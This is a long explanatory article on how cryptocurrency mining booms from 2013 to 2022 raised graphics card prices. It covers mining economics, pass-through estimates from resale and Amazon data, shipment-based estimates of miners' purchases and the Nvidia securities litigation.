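# What cryptocurrency mining booms show about sudden demand for chips and about restricting what chips can do

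## How mining turned graphics cards into income-earning machines

Cryptocurrency mining means running computers to solve a numerical puzzle in return for newly issued digital coins. Between 2010 and 2022, many miners did this on graphics cards, the circuit boards that PC owners buy mainly to play games. A graphics card carries a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and its own memory. In 2013, in 2017–18 and again in 2020–22, coin prices climbed so steeply that miners bought these cards in bulk. Shops sold out, and card prices rose far above the list price, which is the manufacturer's suggested retail price.

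Nvidia and AMD design nearly all of these GPUs, and they also design chips for artificial intelligence (AI). TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes many of their gaming GPUs and most AI chips. Governments now restrict who may buy those AI chips. The mining years show how a sudden rush of demand affects this supply chain and how one attempt to restrict a chip's use turned out.

### The puzzle, the reward and the pool

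Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, is a public record of payments kept without a bank. Someone still has to settle the order of the payments, or an owner could spend the same coin twice. *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto's 2008 paper proposing the system, gave that job to whoever puts in the most computing.

Miners collect recent payments into a batch called a block and compete to complete it. A miner adds an arbitrary number, the nonce, to the block's header and runs the header through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a number nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If that number is below a target, the miner wins. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so winning takes a great many attempts, but anyone can check the winning nonce with a single calculation. This system is called proof of work. The hash rate of a device or network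 is the number of attempts it makes per second.

The miner who wins each block collects new coins. Bitcoin's reward began at 50 coins per block in 2009 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency and the one that most affected demand for graphics cards, paid two coins (ether) per block in its last years of mining, plus part of the fees that users attach to their payments.

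Bitcoin's software keeps new coins coming at a steady pace by adjusting the network difficulty. Every 2,016 blocks, it compares the time those blocks took with the intended two weeks, then makes mining harder or easier so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart. Taylor (2017) calculated that in mid-2017 miners as a group received 1,800 bitcoin a day, however many machines they ran. Adding machines therefore doesn't increase total output, as it would in most industries, but divides the same daily payout into smaller shares. The payout grows in dollars only when the coin's price rises.

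A single card has only a tiny chance of winning any one block, so miners join pools to earn a steadier income. Buterin (2014), in *On Mining*, considered a machine with one part in 100,000 of Bitcoin's hash rate, at a time when that hash rate was doubling every three months. The machine had an 84 per cent chance of never winning anything in its working life. A pool's operator accepts near misses as evidence of effort and pays a small sum for each one. In Buterin's example, the machine would receive 0.024 bitcoin roughly every hundred blocks, about 4 per cent less than it would earn on average by itself. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (2011) shows that, before fees, a pool leaves a miner's expected payout unchanged but reduces its variance, so that a miner who supplies a hundredth of the pool's hash rate has a hundredth of the variance of mining alone. Pools appeared in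 November 2010, within weeks of the first mining software for GPUs, and gave card owners a fairly regular income.

### What a card earns in a day

With pooling, the income from a card follows from a short formula, which Yaish and Zohar (2020), in *Correct Cryptocurrency ASIC Pricing*, set out for mining machines in general:

daily income = (card's hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × coins issued per day × coin price − electricity

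*The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) puts the Ethereum network's hash rate in early September 2022 at 874 million MH/s. A card making 100 million attempts a second (100 MH/s) would have supplied about one part in 8.7 million of that. Miners received two ether about every 13 seconds, or roughly 13,300 a day, so the card's share would have been about 0.0015 ether a day. At $2,000 per ether, it would have earned $3.04 a day. If it drew 300 watts, Taylor's figure for a GPU in a mining rig, and power cost 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would have cost $1.44 a day, leaving $1.60.

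If the coin price halves, revenue falls to $1.52 and profit to eight cents. Doubling the network's hash rate has the same effect. Because the electricity cost stays the same, profit rises and falls by a much larger percentage than the coin price. Yaish and Zohar stress that losses are limited, because a miner can switch the machine off whenever the electricity costs more than the coins are worth.

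Returns were far better during the booms than in this example. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) reports that Nvidia's RTX 3080 earned an estimated $11.75 a day in revenue in September 2021. Before electricity costs, the card could earn back its $699 list price in about 60 days, or the $1,661 that resellers had charged on average that summer in about 140 days, provided that the coin price did not fall and the mining difficulty did not rise.

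In Wilson's model, miners will pay up to the income they expect from a card, and everyone else will pay up to the private benefit they get from using it. A gamer's benefit does not depend on the price of ether, and a gamer usually needs only one card. A miner who finds one card profitable will find the tenth nearly as profitable, and some costs fall with scale. Taylor describes the standard home-made rig of the early years, with five GPUs hanging over one cheap motherboard, and a warehouse operation with 69 GPUs cooled by box fans.

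Miners were also in more of a hurry than gamers, because a miner who waits until spring for a card may lose the most profitable part of its life, not just a few months of play. Bitcoin's difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7 per cent every two weeks up to 2017, and Taylor calculated that at this pace a machine earns more than half of its lifetime coins in its first three months. Specialised chips drove much of that growth, so the figure probably overstates the urgency for a card mining Ethereum, though Ethereum miners also had reason to hurry.

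### Why Ethereum suited graphics cards

Bitcoin's mining puzzle consists of simple arithmetic repeated many times. GPUs began to replace ordinary processors for this work in 2010, and Buterin put the speed-up at 10 to 100 times. From 2013, application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips built for one task, outperformed GPUs by a similar factor and replaced them.

Ethereum's designers wanted mining to stay open to people with ordinary computers, so they chose a memory-hard puzzle, Ethash, which is limited by the speed of memory and hardly at all by the speed of arithmetic. The mining software first builds a large dataset, which it replaces with a slightly bigger one about every five days. Each attempt at the puzzle then reads 64 pieces of that dataset, 128 bytes each, from unpredictable positions. The dataset is too big to fit inside a processor, so every read has to go to separate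 memory chips. Each attempt reads about eight kilobytes, so a card making 100 million attempts a second must move about 820 gigabytes a second between its memory and its GPU. Graphics cards can do this because games also need very fast memory.

A custom chip for Ethash can omit a GPU's graphics circuits but still needs memory. *EIP-1057*, a proposal to replace Ethash with a puzzle even better suited to GPUs, estimates the possible gain from custom hardware at about 2 times for Ethash, compared with about 1,000 times for the puzzles used by Bitcoin and Litecoin, an early rival to Bitcoin. Litecoin's puzzle also uses memory, but at most 128 kilobytes, which fits easily on a chip. Custom Ethash machines eventually reached the market. *EIP-1057* put their share of the network at up to 40 per cent, whereas Kiffer and colleagues considered their use "not prominent".

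### Three booms, 2013 to 2022

A bitcoin was worth $13 at the end of 2012. The price peaked on 29 November 2013, at $1,127 according to Fortune (2021) and $1,242 according to Taylor. By then ASICs were already replacing graphics cards in Bitcoin mining, and many card owners had moved to Litecoin, whose hash rate more than quadrupled between June and December. Gamers Nexus' *Video Card Prices Could Normalize as Cryptocurrencies Crash* (2013) reports that nearly all current AMD cards were selling out online and that one model's price rose from $90 to $180 within a week or two. Bitcoin had lost almost half its value by mid-December, but in February 2014 the cheapest Radeon R9 290X, an AMD card with a list price of $549, cost $900. Bitcoin bottomed out at $172 in January 2015.

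Ethereum launched in July 2015 and drove the next boom. Its currency, ether, rose from under $10 on 1 January 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that penalised Nvidia for omitting information about mining from its reports to investors. Morris (2017), in *Why Bitcoin is Boosting Graphics Card Sales and Not Their Manufacturers’ Stocks*, reported that a single card could make about $100 a month in profit where electricity was cheap. Coin prices then fell through 2018, and miners stopped buying.

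The third boom built up from late 2020, soon after Nvidia launched its RTX 30 series. By early September 2021 ether was worth about $3,800, and the network was issuing some $50 million of it a day. China, then home to a large part of the world's mining, announced a crackdown in May 2021. Provinces closed mines over the following weeks, and in September the authorities declared all cryptocurrency trading illegal. Miners there had to shut down, sell their machines or ship them abroad. Ethereum's network recovered and kept growing into 2022, but card prices fell as coin prices did. An index of GPU prices dropped 40 per cent between December 2021 and April 2022, and Fortune (2022) reported a further average fall of 15 per cent in May.

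On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched from proof of work to a system in which people who lock up coins as a deposit take turns adding blocks. The switch, known as the Merge, ended ether mining that day. Miners had kept going almost until the end. Kiffer and colleagues found that just before the switch, the network's hash rate was only 18.6 per cent below its all-time high.

### From chip designer to buyer

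A graphics card passes through several companies before it reaches its user. Nvidia or AMD designs the GPU and orders it from a foundry, a company such as TSMC or Samsung that manufactures chips designed by other firms. Memory makers, mainly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, supply the fast memory. Board makers such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte combine the GPU and memory with a circuit board, a cooler and power parts. They sell the finished cards under their own brands, as Nvidia and AMD also do with some cards. Distributors supply the cards to retailers, and some buyers resell them on sites such as eBay or StockX. Each company sets its own price, and when the Radeon R9 290X reached $900, PC Perspective (2014) pointed out that the extra money was not going to AMD. Because so many companies stand between the designer and the final buyer, the designer also has little information about who buys the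 cards. The SEC found that Nvidia could not track which of its gaming GPUs went to miners.

### How far the booms are natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that changes one condition for some people or goods and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, so a researcher can compare the two groups almost as in a trial. Mining booms come close, because coin prices rose for reasons unrelated to gaming or chip-making, yet raised demand for some hardware and not for other hardware. In the first boom, the cards that sold out were AMD's, which were much better for mining Litecoin. PC Perspective noticed that large 1,200-watt power supplies, which mining rigs need, were also running short, while memory and ordinary processors, which rigs barely use, were not.

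But shortages also happen without miners. PC Perspective recalled that Nvidia's GTX 680 had been out of stock for more than two months after its launch in 2012, before any of these booms. The AMD shortage of December 2013 fell in the Christmas shopping season. CoinDesk's *Radeon GPUs in Demand as Litecoin Mining Difficulty Increases* accepted that miners were buying Radeon cards but doubted that they had caused the shortage, since nobody had sales data from AMD, its board partners or the distributors.

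The third boom was the largest and is the hardest to interpret. The pandemic had sent people home to work and play on their computers, and a worldwide chip shortage was limiting production. Wilson notes that supply was therefore short just as demand from both gamers and miners was growing. The RTX 30 cards sold out at once in September 2020, months before ether's steepest rise, so mining cannot fully explain the shortage. Because all of these causes affected prices in 2021, isolating the effect of mining requires either comparing cards that were good and bad at mining or closely examining how card prices moved with ether's price from day to day.

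The Merge ended Ethereum mining everywhere on a single day in September 2022, for reasons unrelated to the card market, which helps isolate mining's effect on card prices. But Ethereum's developers had promised the switch for years and repeatedly postponed it, so owners had reason to sell early. Kiffer and colleagues found that resale values were already falling in the months before the Merge, and a comparison of prices just before and just after it would miss that part of the effect.

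## How coin prices reached card prices

When shops have fewer graphics cards than people want, the price settles at what the last person to get one, whom economists call the marginal buyer, will pay. That buyer is usually a gamer, but during a mining boom it may be a miner. Wilson built a model of card prices on this difference and tested it on the 2021 resale market.

### Who sets the price of a card

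Suppose that miners are the marginal buyers of a particular card. They will go on outbidding each other as long as the card promises a profit, and they will stop when its price equals the income they expect from it:

C = a × H × E × T

C is the price of the card, H is its hash rate, E is the price of ether, a is the ether the network pays each day per unit of hash rate, and T is the number of days the miner expects to mine. Wilson assumes that miners take today's ether price as their best guess of the future price.

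If gamers value a different card so highly that they outbid the miners, its price equals the private benefit, B, that the marginal gamer gets from it. The formula becomes C = B, so the card's price does not depend on ether. A miner who bought this card would lose money, because B is more than a × H × E × T.

Dividing the miners' formula by the hash rate gives C ÷ H = a × E × T. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the card, so all the models that miners buy should cost the same per unit of hash rate, and models that only gamers buy should cost more. The pass-through is the percentage change in card prices that goes with a 1 per cent change in the price of ether. The formula implies a pass-through of exactly one for a mined card and zero for any other. Wilson tested only whether it was above zero for the mined cards, but the measured figures are all well below one.

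An RTX 3080 earned $11.75 a day from mining in September 2021, before electricity costs, so a card bought at the average resale price of $1,661 would have taken 141 days to pay for itself. In the model, this is T, the mining time a buyer at that price must have expected.

Wilson used the income from a single day, after ether had recovered, and the average card price over the summer. Other months give much longer payback times. TechSpot (2021), a hardware site that averaged completed eBay sales each month, reported that an RTX 3090 earned $12 to $14 a day in May and about $7 in June, while the average price of a new one fell from $3,628 to $2,962. At those prices, the payback time was about 280 days in May and more than 420 in June. If the formula had held exactly with a constant T, the price would have halved along with the income.

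### What the formula leaves out

A fuller version subtracts the daily cost of electricity and adds R, the sum for which the miner expects to sell the card afterwards:

C = (a × H × E − electricity) × T + R

Electricity costs make card prices more sensitive to the price of ether. An RTX 3080 earns $10.31 a day after paying $1.44 for power, the figure from the earlier example of a 300-watt card. This lengthens the payback time at the resale price from 141 days to 161. A 10 per cent rise in the price of ether raises the miner's profit by about 11 per cent, so the pass-through to card prices is slightly above one.

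Resale value, by contrast, reduces the pass-through because it depends partly on what gamers will pay. A miner who buys a card for $1,661 and is confident of reselling it to a gamer for $699 needs to recover only $962 from mining. Ether affects only that $962, so the pass-through falls to about 0.58.

Rising difficulty probably matters most. Wilson treats the payout rate, a, as a constant, but it falls whenever miners plug in more cards. Suppose ether rises by 10 per cent and miners expect the network's hash rate to grow by 8 per cent in response. Each card's income then rises by only about 2 per cent, and miners will pay at most that much more for a card.

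How much a coin boom raises card prices therefore depends on how quickly factories can supply more cards. If few new cards arrive, the hash rate can't grow much, and most of the gain goes into the price of existing cards. If factories can make as many cards as miners want, the hash rate rises until the gain is gone, and cards keep selling for roughly what they cost to make and distribute. Prices should move most when supply is tight, as it was in 2021.

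A more recent mining rush shows how quickly rising difficulty can cut a card's income. Miners of Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in the spring of 2026, multiply large matrices, the same operation that AI models rely on. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026), an RTX 5090 was earning about $33.80 a day from Pearl until miners rented large numbers of cloud machines to join in. The network's difficulty then climbed steeply, the coin's price fell, and the card's daily income dropped to $17.19. A buyer who had paid for a card on the assumption that it would earn $33.80 a day for a few hundred days would have overpaid.

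Difficulty can also cushion miners when the coin price falls. Ether lost 34 per cent between May and June 2021, and Ethereum's difficulty fell by about 11 per cent as some miners gave up, which raised the payout of those who stayed. But the lower coin price and a sharp drop in transaction fees still halved mining income.

High card prices limit miners' demand. In January 2018, with ether at about $1,000, Fortune (2018) noted that higher GPU prices were cutting miners' profits and might cap sales to them. This is the model's zero-profit condition, under which miners bid up a card's price until it equals what the card is likely to earn, then stop buying.

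T is the hardest term to estimate. *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations* (2018) assumes from experience that a card's mining value falls to zero in 18 months, or sooner where electricity is expensive. It also treats the card differently from the rest of the rig, because the card's price follows the value of the coins it can mine on the day of purchase, while the other parts keep their price and outlast it. An RTX 3080 that earned $11.75 a day for 18 months would have brought in more than $6,300, nearly four times its resale price in the summer of 2021, so buyers did not expect that income to last. They had good reason, since the Ethereum Foundation was then planning to end mining in early 2022.

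### Four cards on a resale site

Wilson took market prices from the resale site StockX because shops were almost always sold out of RTX 30 cards at list price. StockX handles only unused cards, inspects them before delivery, and publishes bids and asking prices. Wilson collected its daily average prices for four of Nvidia's own-brand cards from 3 June to 1 September 2021 and regressed each card's daily percentage price change on ether's. Wilson left out cards from other makers because they often went a day without a sale.

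The table shows the results for each card, including the list price per unit of hash rate and the payback time, both calculated from Wilson's figures.

| Card | List price | Average resale price | List price per MH/s | Resale price per MH/s | Payback at resale price | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | $12.37 | $19.05 | 159 days | 0.08 (not significant) |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | $7.14 | $16.97 | 141 days | 0.22 |
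| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | $8.08 | $17.85 | 149 days | 0.05 (not significant) |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | $6.63 | $17.05 | 142 days | 0.19 |

The payback time for the 3060 Ti uses a corrected income figure. Wilson lists $5.55 a day, but the card would have earned about $7.23 if it had made as much from Ethereum per unit of hash rate as the other three cards.

The resale prices per unit of hash rate are good evidence for the model. Nvidia's list prices ranged from $6.63 per unit for the 3060 Ti to $12.37 for the 3090. On StockX the four cards' prices per unit were within about 12 per cent of each other, as they would be if many of the buyers were paying for hash rate. The 3060 Ti sold for 257 per cent of its list price, and the 3090 for only 154 per cent.

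The daily changes give weaker support. Pass-through was clearly above zero only for the two cards that were cheapest per unit of hash rate, as the model predicts, but the estimates are imprecise. With 90 daily observations, the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.07 to 0.36 for the 3080 and from about −0.15 to 0.26 for the 3070. The two cards could have had the same true pass-through, so the results do not establish that ether affected the price of the 3080 but not the 3070. The 3070's resale price per unit of hash rate was also only 5 per cent higher than the 3080's, a small gap for separating cards that miners buy from cards they don't.

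Daily changes in ether's price explained very little of the variation in card prices. The adjusted R², the share of the variation that the regression accounts for, was 0.08 for the 3080, 0.03 for the 3060 Ti and about zero for the other two. Some of the unexplained variation is noise from a thin market, and some may come from timing. StockX's prices average a day's sales, while Wilson's ether prices are closing prices, so part of an evening jump in ether would show up in the next day's card price. By that summer Nvidia was also selling versions of some cards that it had deliberately slowed for mining, but Wilson used the hash rates of unrestricted cards.

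When Wilson extended the window to 4 December, the 3080's pass-through fell to 0.15, and the 3060 Ti's fell to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant. Since the longer window includes the original summer, pass-through in the autumn must have been lower still. Wilson attributes the decline to the approaching end of Ethereum mining. The fuller formula shows how this could happen. As T shrinks, mining accounts for less of a card's price and resale to gamers for more, so the price of ether has less effect. But the 3060 Ti's coefficient fell from 0.19 to 0.03 when the sample doubled, so the original estimate may never have been reliable.

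A sharp fall in prices a few weeks before Wilson's window gives almost the same pass-through. Bloomberg News' *You can already see Ethereum-mining chips starting to get cheaper* (2021) reported that the RTX 3080 fell on StockX from a peak of $2,594 on 14 May to $2,340 a week later, a drop of 9.8 per cent. Ether had fallen 42 per cent from its 12 May peak, so the pass-through was 0.23.

Card prices responded more over a longer period. Prices of the nine new cards that TechSpot tracked in both May and June fell by an average of 18 per cent while ether fell by 34 per cent, a pass-through of about 0.5. TechSpot thought that resale prices react slowly and had also lagged behind mining income when both were rising. A reseller who paid $2,000 for a card in May would naturally wait a while before selling at a loss.

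### One card on Amazon in three countries

If card prices take weeks to adjust, a regression on same-day changes will miss most of the effect. In *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, Torres-González (2025) used a method designed for slow adjustment. The data are daily Amazon prices of one AMD card, the RX 6700 XT, in three countries from 26 April 2021 to 28 April 2022. The card's list price was about $480, but its Amazon price averaged $998 in the United States, $1,133 in Germany and $880 in Japan.

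Torres-González tested whether card and ether prices were cointegrated, meaning that each price drifts without returning to any fixed level, but some weighted difference between them keeps returning to one. The first step was to regress the logarithm of the card price on the logarithm of the ether price and a time trend. The coefficient on ether, which is the long-run pass-through, was 0.31 in the United States, 0.33 in Germany and 0.60 in Japan. Torres-González then tested whether the gaps between actual and predicted card prices kept closing, and finally regressed each day's change in the card price on that day's change in the ether price and the previous day's gap.

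Same-day changes in the ether price had no significant effect on card prices in any of the three countries. But each day the American price closed about 7.7 per cent of the remaining gap, the German price 13.7 per cent and the Japanese price 10.9 per cent. Torres-González translates these rates into 14, 7 and 10 days to return to equilibrium, though only about two thirds of a gap closes in those times.

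Finding no same-day effect does not contradict Wilson, because buyers and sellers on StockX change their bids all day, while an Amazon price moves only when a seller changes it. The German and Japanese results have a bigger problem in the first step of the method.

Cointegration only makes sense for series that drift. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, starts from series each known to be non-stationary, meaning they don't settle back to a fixed level or trend. Torres-González tested for drift and found it in ether and the American card price, but not in the German card price, whose test statistic of −4.4 was beyond even the 1 per cent threshold of −3.98. The Japanese price also passed as stationary, at −3.48 against a 5 per cent threshold of −3.42. If a card's price keeps returning to its own level, the gaps left over from a regression on ether will also tend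 to close, whether or not the two are related. Using simulations, Hjalmarsson and Österholm, in *A Residual-Based Cointegration Test for Near Unit Root Variables*, showed that standard tests find cointegration far too often when the series drift less than the tests assume. So the German and Japanese tests, which look the strongest of the three, provide little evidence about whether ether and card prices were linked.

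The American case fails for a different reason. Its test statistic was −3.2, and Torres-González compared it with a threshold of −2.87, the usual one for testing whether a single series drifts. But these gaps come from a regression whose coefficients are fitted to make them as small as possible. This makes the gaps look steadier than they are, so the test needs a stricter threshold. In an example with 144 observations from the statistical software firm Estima, MacKinnon's thresholds for two variables are about −3.3 at the 5 per cent level and −3.97 at the 1 per cent level, so −3.2 just misses the 5 per cent threshold. The regression also includes a time trend, which makes the required threshold stricter still.

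Without cointegration, the long-run figures describe how two prices moved together over one rise and one fall, and their apparent precision means little. A pass-through of around 0.3 is still plausible, as it lies between the daily and monthly figures for 2021. The trend term implies that the American price fell by roughly a third over the year for reasons other than ether's price, perhaps because supply was improving or buyers expected mining to end.

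The RX 6700 XT was also an odd card to choose. TechSpot considered it worse for mining than Nvidia's comparable cards and even than AMD's older RX 5700 XT. That makes it closer to a gamer's card in Wilson's terms, so its price should not have followed ether's. If it did, the most likely reason is one that Wilson's model rules out. When miners bid up the price of the RTX 3080, gamers who can't afford one bid up the price of the 6700 XT instead. B, the value gamers place on a card, depends on what the alternatives cost, so it can rise with ether's price even if no miner buys that card.

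### Mining and its rivals as explanations

The Economist's 2021 article *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* found that used-card prices moved "nearly in lockstep" with ether's, and noted that RTX 3080s had fetched up to $2,400. The direction and rough timing fit the other data, but "lockstep" is too strong, since card prices moved by between a fifth and a half as much as ether. Two prices that both climb through a boom will also look closely tied even if something else is driving one of them. Torres-González cites an earlier regression by Islam and colleagues in which ether's price explained 80 per cent of the variation in the price of AMD's RX 570. When Wilson compared daily changes, the highest figure was 8 per cent.

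A more convincing test compares cards that differ mainly in how well they mine. The memory on Nvidia's GTX 1650 is too small and too slow for the card to be much use for mining Ethereum. Between May and June 2021 its average used price on eBay fell 1 per cent, from $299 to $295, while the price of the GTX 1660 Ti fell 18 per cent and that of AMD's RX 5700 XT, an excellent mining card, fell 24 per cent. Demand from people stuck at home would have had no reason to weaken only for the cards that miners liked.

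TechSpot also treated the RTX 2070 as the 5700 XT's closest rival for gaming. A used 5700 XT cost $346 more than a used 2070 in May and $217 more in June. That premium fell by 37 per cent in a month when ether fell by 34 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the 2070 can mine too and mining income fell by more than ether's price did. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if a card's price is a gaming value that changes slowly plus a mining value that follows the coin's price.

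Mining explains the swings in 2021 card prices better than it explains how high they were to begin with. The GTX 1650 was selling used for $295, almost twice its $150 list price, and that premium barely moved when mining income halved. Demand from gamers pushed out of the market for better cards may explain some of that premium, but the general shortage probably explains much of the rest.

Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, made the same kind of comparison using rental prices during the 2026 rush for Pearl. After public mining software was released in May, the price of renting cheaper GPUs on the marketplace vast.ai rose by about 38 per cent, and the share of them in use rose from 57 to 94 per cent. The price of renting data-centre GPUs, which cost more and attracted fewer miners, rose by about 15 per cent. Basu attributes the 15 per cent to general demand for AI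 computing and the other 23 percentage points to mining. This assumes that prices for both kinds of GPU would have risen equally without the rush, which is reasonable because they had been stable for the previous six months. However, some miners also rented data-centre GPUs, and if they raised those prices, the estimate of mining's effect is too low.

Pandemic demand helps explain why the RTX 30 cards sold out at their launch in 2020, but it accounts less well for high card prices the following summer. People building a PC for work or play at home need a processor as well as a graphics card, yet by June 2021 most processors had returned to list price, and TechSpot dropped them from its monthly survey. The market analyst Jon Peddie, in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, accepted that home working had raised demand but argued that buyers should have satisfied that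 need by then.

Component costs are a stronger alternative explanation for the rise in card prices. Peddie reported that the prices of some graphics card parts other than the GPU had risen by as much as 70 per cent since the start of 2021, and that memory was the second most expensive part of the card. TechSpot reported similar complaints about the cost of wafers, raw components and shipping. But mining demand probably caused some of these increases too, by raising the price of memory. An analysis by the research firm TrendForce, carried by TechPowerUp, found that spot prices for graphics memory had closely followed the price of ether and plummeted when ether lost more than half its value within two months.

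Tariffs are the easiest explanation to test, because American import duties shouldn't affect German shoppers. In June 2021 an RTX 3070 with a German list price of about €520 cost more than €1,100, and in Australia the same card sold for two and a half times its list price. Windows Central's *Ether prices continue to fall as affordable graphics card prospects improve* reported that German card prices then began to return towards list price as ether fell. Torres-González's averages also put the German price above the American one, but German shop prices normally include value-added tax at 19 per cent, while American prices leave out sales tax. Without the tax, the German average is about $950, slightly below the American $998. Tariffs may have raised American prices somewhat, but they can't explain why the card sold for double its list price in both Europe and America.

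Card prices can also rise sharply without a mining boom. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that the cheapest cards in stock across ten countries had become 35 per cent more expensive in three months, and Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, pointed to the rising cost of graphics memory. Card prices alone could have suggested another mining boom. The evidence that miners raised prices in 2021 is stronger because prices fell most for the cards miners wanted, in the month when mining became less profitable.

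### Who kept the markup

In the summer of 2021, someone who bought an RTX 3080 at its $699 list price and sold it on StockX at the average price made $962 before fees. That was more than Nvidia, the memory makers, the board's manufacturer and the shop together had received for the card. Peddie warned readers not to rush to buy AMD or Nvidia shares because of such prices, since the chip makers weren't getting the increase. He wrote that distributors and retailers were getting some of it, and speculators even more. Prices on eBay were almost consistently twice those in the shops.

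Manufacturers also captured some of the increase. TechSpot reported that board makers had raised their prices a little with each delivery for several months, to get closer to resellers' prices, and that this slowed once cards began to sit on shelves. Suppliers of memory and other scarce parts also charged more. Nvidia sold cards in large numbers, and in June 2021 it released new models with higher list prices. The RTX 3080 Ti was listed at $1,200, against $700 for the 3080. It was a faster card, but the extra $500 probably captured some of what buyers were already willing to pay. Resellers still charged 82 per cent above list price for it that month, compared with 178 per cent for the 3080.

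People who already owned a suitable card gained too. In June a used RX 5700 XT sold for about $900, more than double its original list price, and a new RX 6700 XT cost about the same. An owner with no interest in mining could sell the old card to a miner and replace it, at almost no cost, with one much faster for games.

Miners who paid the full resale price did worst. The price already included most of the income they could expect from the card, so the seller received that money up front and the miners alone bore the risk that ether would fall. Someone who bought an RTX 3080 at the May peak of $2,594 saw mining income halve within weeks.

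## How many cards miners bought, and why nobody knew

Because the chip makers sold through a chain of other companies, they missed out on most of the markup and could not see who bought the cards. A board maker's order showed Nvidia only how many GPUs that firm wanted.

Analysts, consultants and investors' lawyers therefore estimated miners' purchases indirectly, by comparing card sales with PC sales, adding up miners' spending or working backwards from the hash rate of the mining networks. Two estimates for 2021 differ more than threefold. Miners' purchases in 2017–18 became the subject of a lawsuit because Nvidia had told investors that mining was a small part of its business. The company did not agree to settle until November 2026.

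### What Nvidia could see

In August 2018 an analyst asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, how much of the company's gaming business had come from mining. Huang said this was hard to estimate because many gamers could mine while they slept, which made it unclear whether they had bought the card for games or for mining. Miners who could not get Nvidia's mining-only cards had also gone to ordinary shops, which Huang said "probably happened a great deal" (*In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

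Large miners were easier to spot. In *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, summarised what former employees had told investors who were suing Nvidia. The court had to treat these accounts as true at that stage of the case. A former account manager in China described mining firms ordering 50,000 or 100,000 gaming cards at a time from Nvidia's partners. A former product director said that groups of miners came to Nvidia's headquarters about twice a month to buy cheap gaming cards in bulk, and that Nvidia sent them to a distributor. A former employee in Moscow knew of a shop that had sold 2,000 cards to one customer, and estimated that miners bought half of the Nvidia gaming GPUs sold in Russia in the first half of 2018.

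The former account manager also said that Nvidia could see how people used their cards through GeForce Experience, a program it bundled with them. If so, Nvidia had better information about how its cards were used than its orders provided, at least for cards whose owners ran the program.

In a September 2017 presentation, Nvidia's sales team in China estimated that miners there had bought 1.5 million gaming cards since January. The team recommended selling miners more cards and listed ten large mining firms, with contact details and each firm's monthly demand. Nvidia's lawyers replied that these were estimates of unknown reliability and that nobody had shown that Huang or Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, ever received them. Nobody had an exact count, but some Nvidia staff had good reason to think the number was large.

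### Comparing cards with PCs

Peddie's research firm has tracked graphics card shipments since 1985, and its method needs no information about buyers. It divides the number of cards shipped by the number of PCs shipped. In the 1980s every PC had a graphics card. As makers built basic graphics into other chips, the ratio slowly fell, to about 34 per cent in 2014. Miners raise the ratio because they plug many cards into one cheap computer. Peddie assumes that they buy no PCs at all, so the method attributes any jump above the trend to them.

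During the 2016–18 boom the ratio went as high as 70 per cent. If the 34 per cent of 2014 is taken as the baseline, 36 of every 70 cards shipped at the peak, or about half, were surplus. The ratio later fell to 25 per cent and then climbed back to 50. Peddie concluded that miners and speculators took about 25 per cent of cards in the first quarter of 2021, or about 700,000 units worth about $500 million. These figures cover only mid-range and high-end desktop cards, which were the most profitable for mining.

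The result depends heavily on the normal ratio of cards to PCs, which Peddie has to infer from the trend. If 50 cards ship for every 100 PCs and the normal number is 25, miners took half of the cards. If the normal number is 37 or 38, they took a quarter. Both normal numbers are defensible, since the ratio was 34 before the previous boom and 25 after it.

A fall in PC sales raises the ratio too. Suppose makers normally ship 40 cards and 100 PCs. If a parts shortage cuts PC production to 80 while card shipments stay the same, the ratio rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and the method assigns a fifth of the cards to miners even if miners bought none. PC shipments fell in the first quarter of 2021. Gamers who bought new cards for old PCs also raised the ratio, and many were trying to do so soon after the launch of the RTX 30 series.

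Card shortages can have the opposite effect, making the method undercount miners' purchases. If factories can ship only 40 cards per 100 PCs, miners could buy 20 of them without changing the ratio, because gamers would get 20 fewer. The method measures how far total shipments exceeded the trend, which equals miners' purchases only when factories can fill everyone's orders. Peddie accepted that the model was less precise in 2021 than in 2017 because of the shortages.

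Peddie also acknowledged smaller gaps. Gamers who occasionally mine look like other gamers, and some amateurs buy a whole PC to mine with. Speculators were using programs to find cards in shops and buy them immediately, and the cards they resold on eBay might have gone to gamers or miners.

The dollar figure looks low. It works out to about $714 a card, but Peddie's firm also reported average prices that quarter of $1,358 for high-end cards and $1,062 for cheaper ones. At those prices, 700,000 cards would have cost between $740 million and $950 million. Peddie had warned that prices were changing too fast for a proper valuation.

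### Adding up what miners spent

Bitpro Consulting estimated that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs over about 18 months, Bloomberg reported. Tom's Hardware converted that figure into cards in *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze*. The average desktop card sold for $1,056 in 2021, so $15 billion would have bought about 14.2 million. Makers shipped about 73.55 million desktop cards between October 2020 and March 2022, which gives miners a share of 19 per cent.

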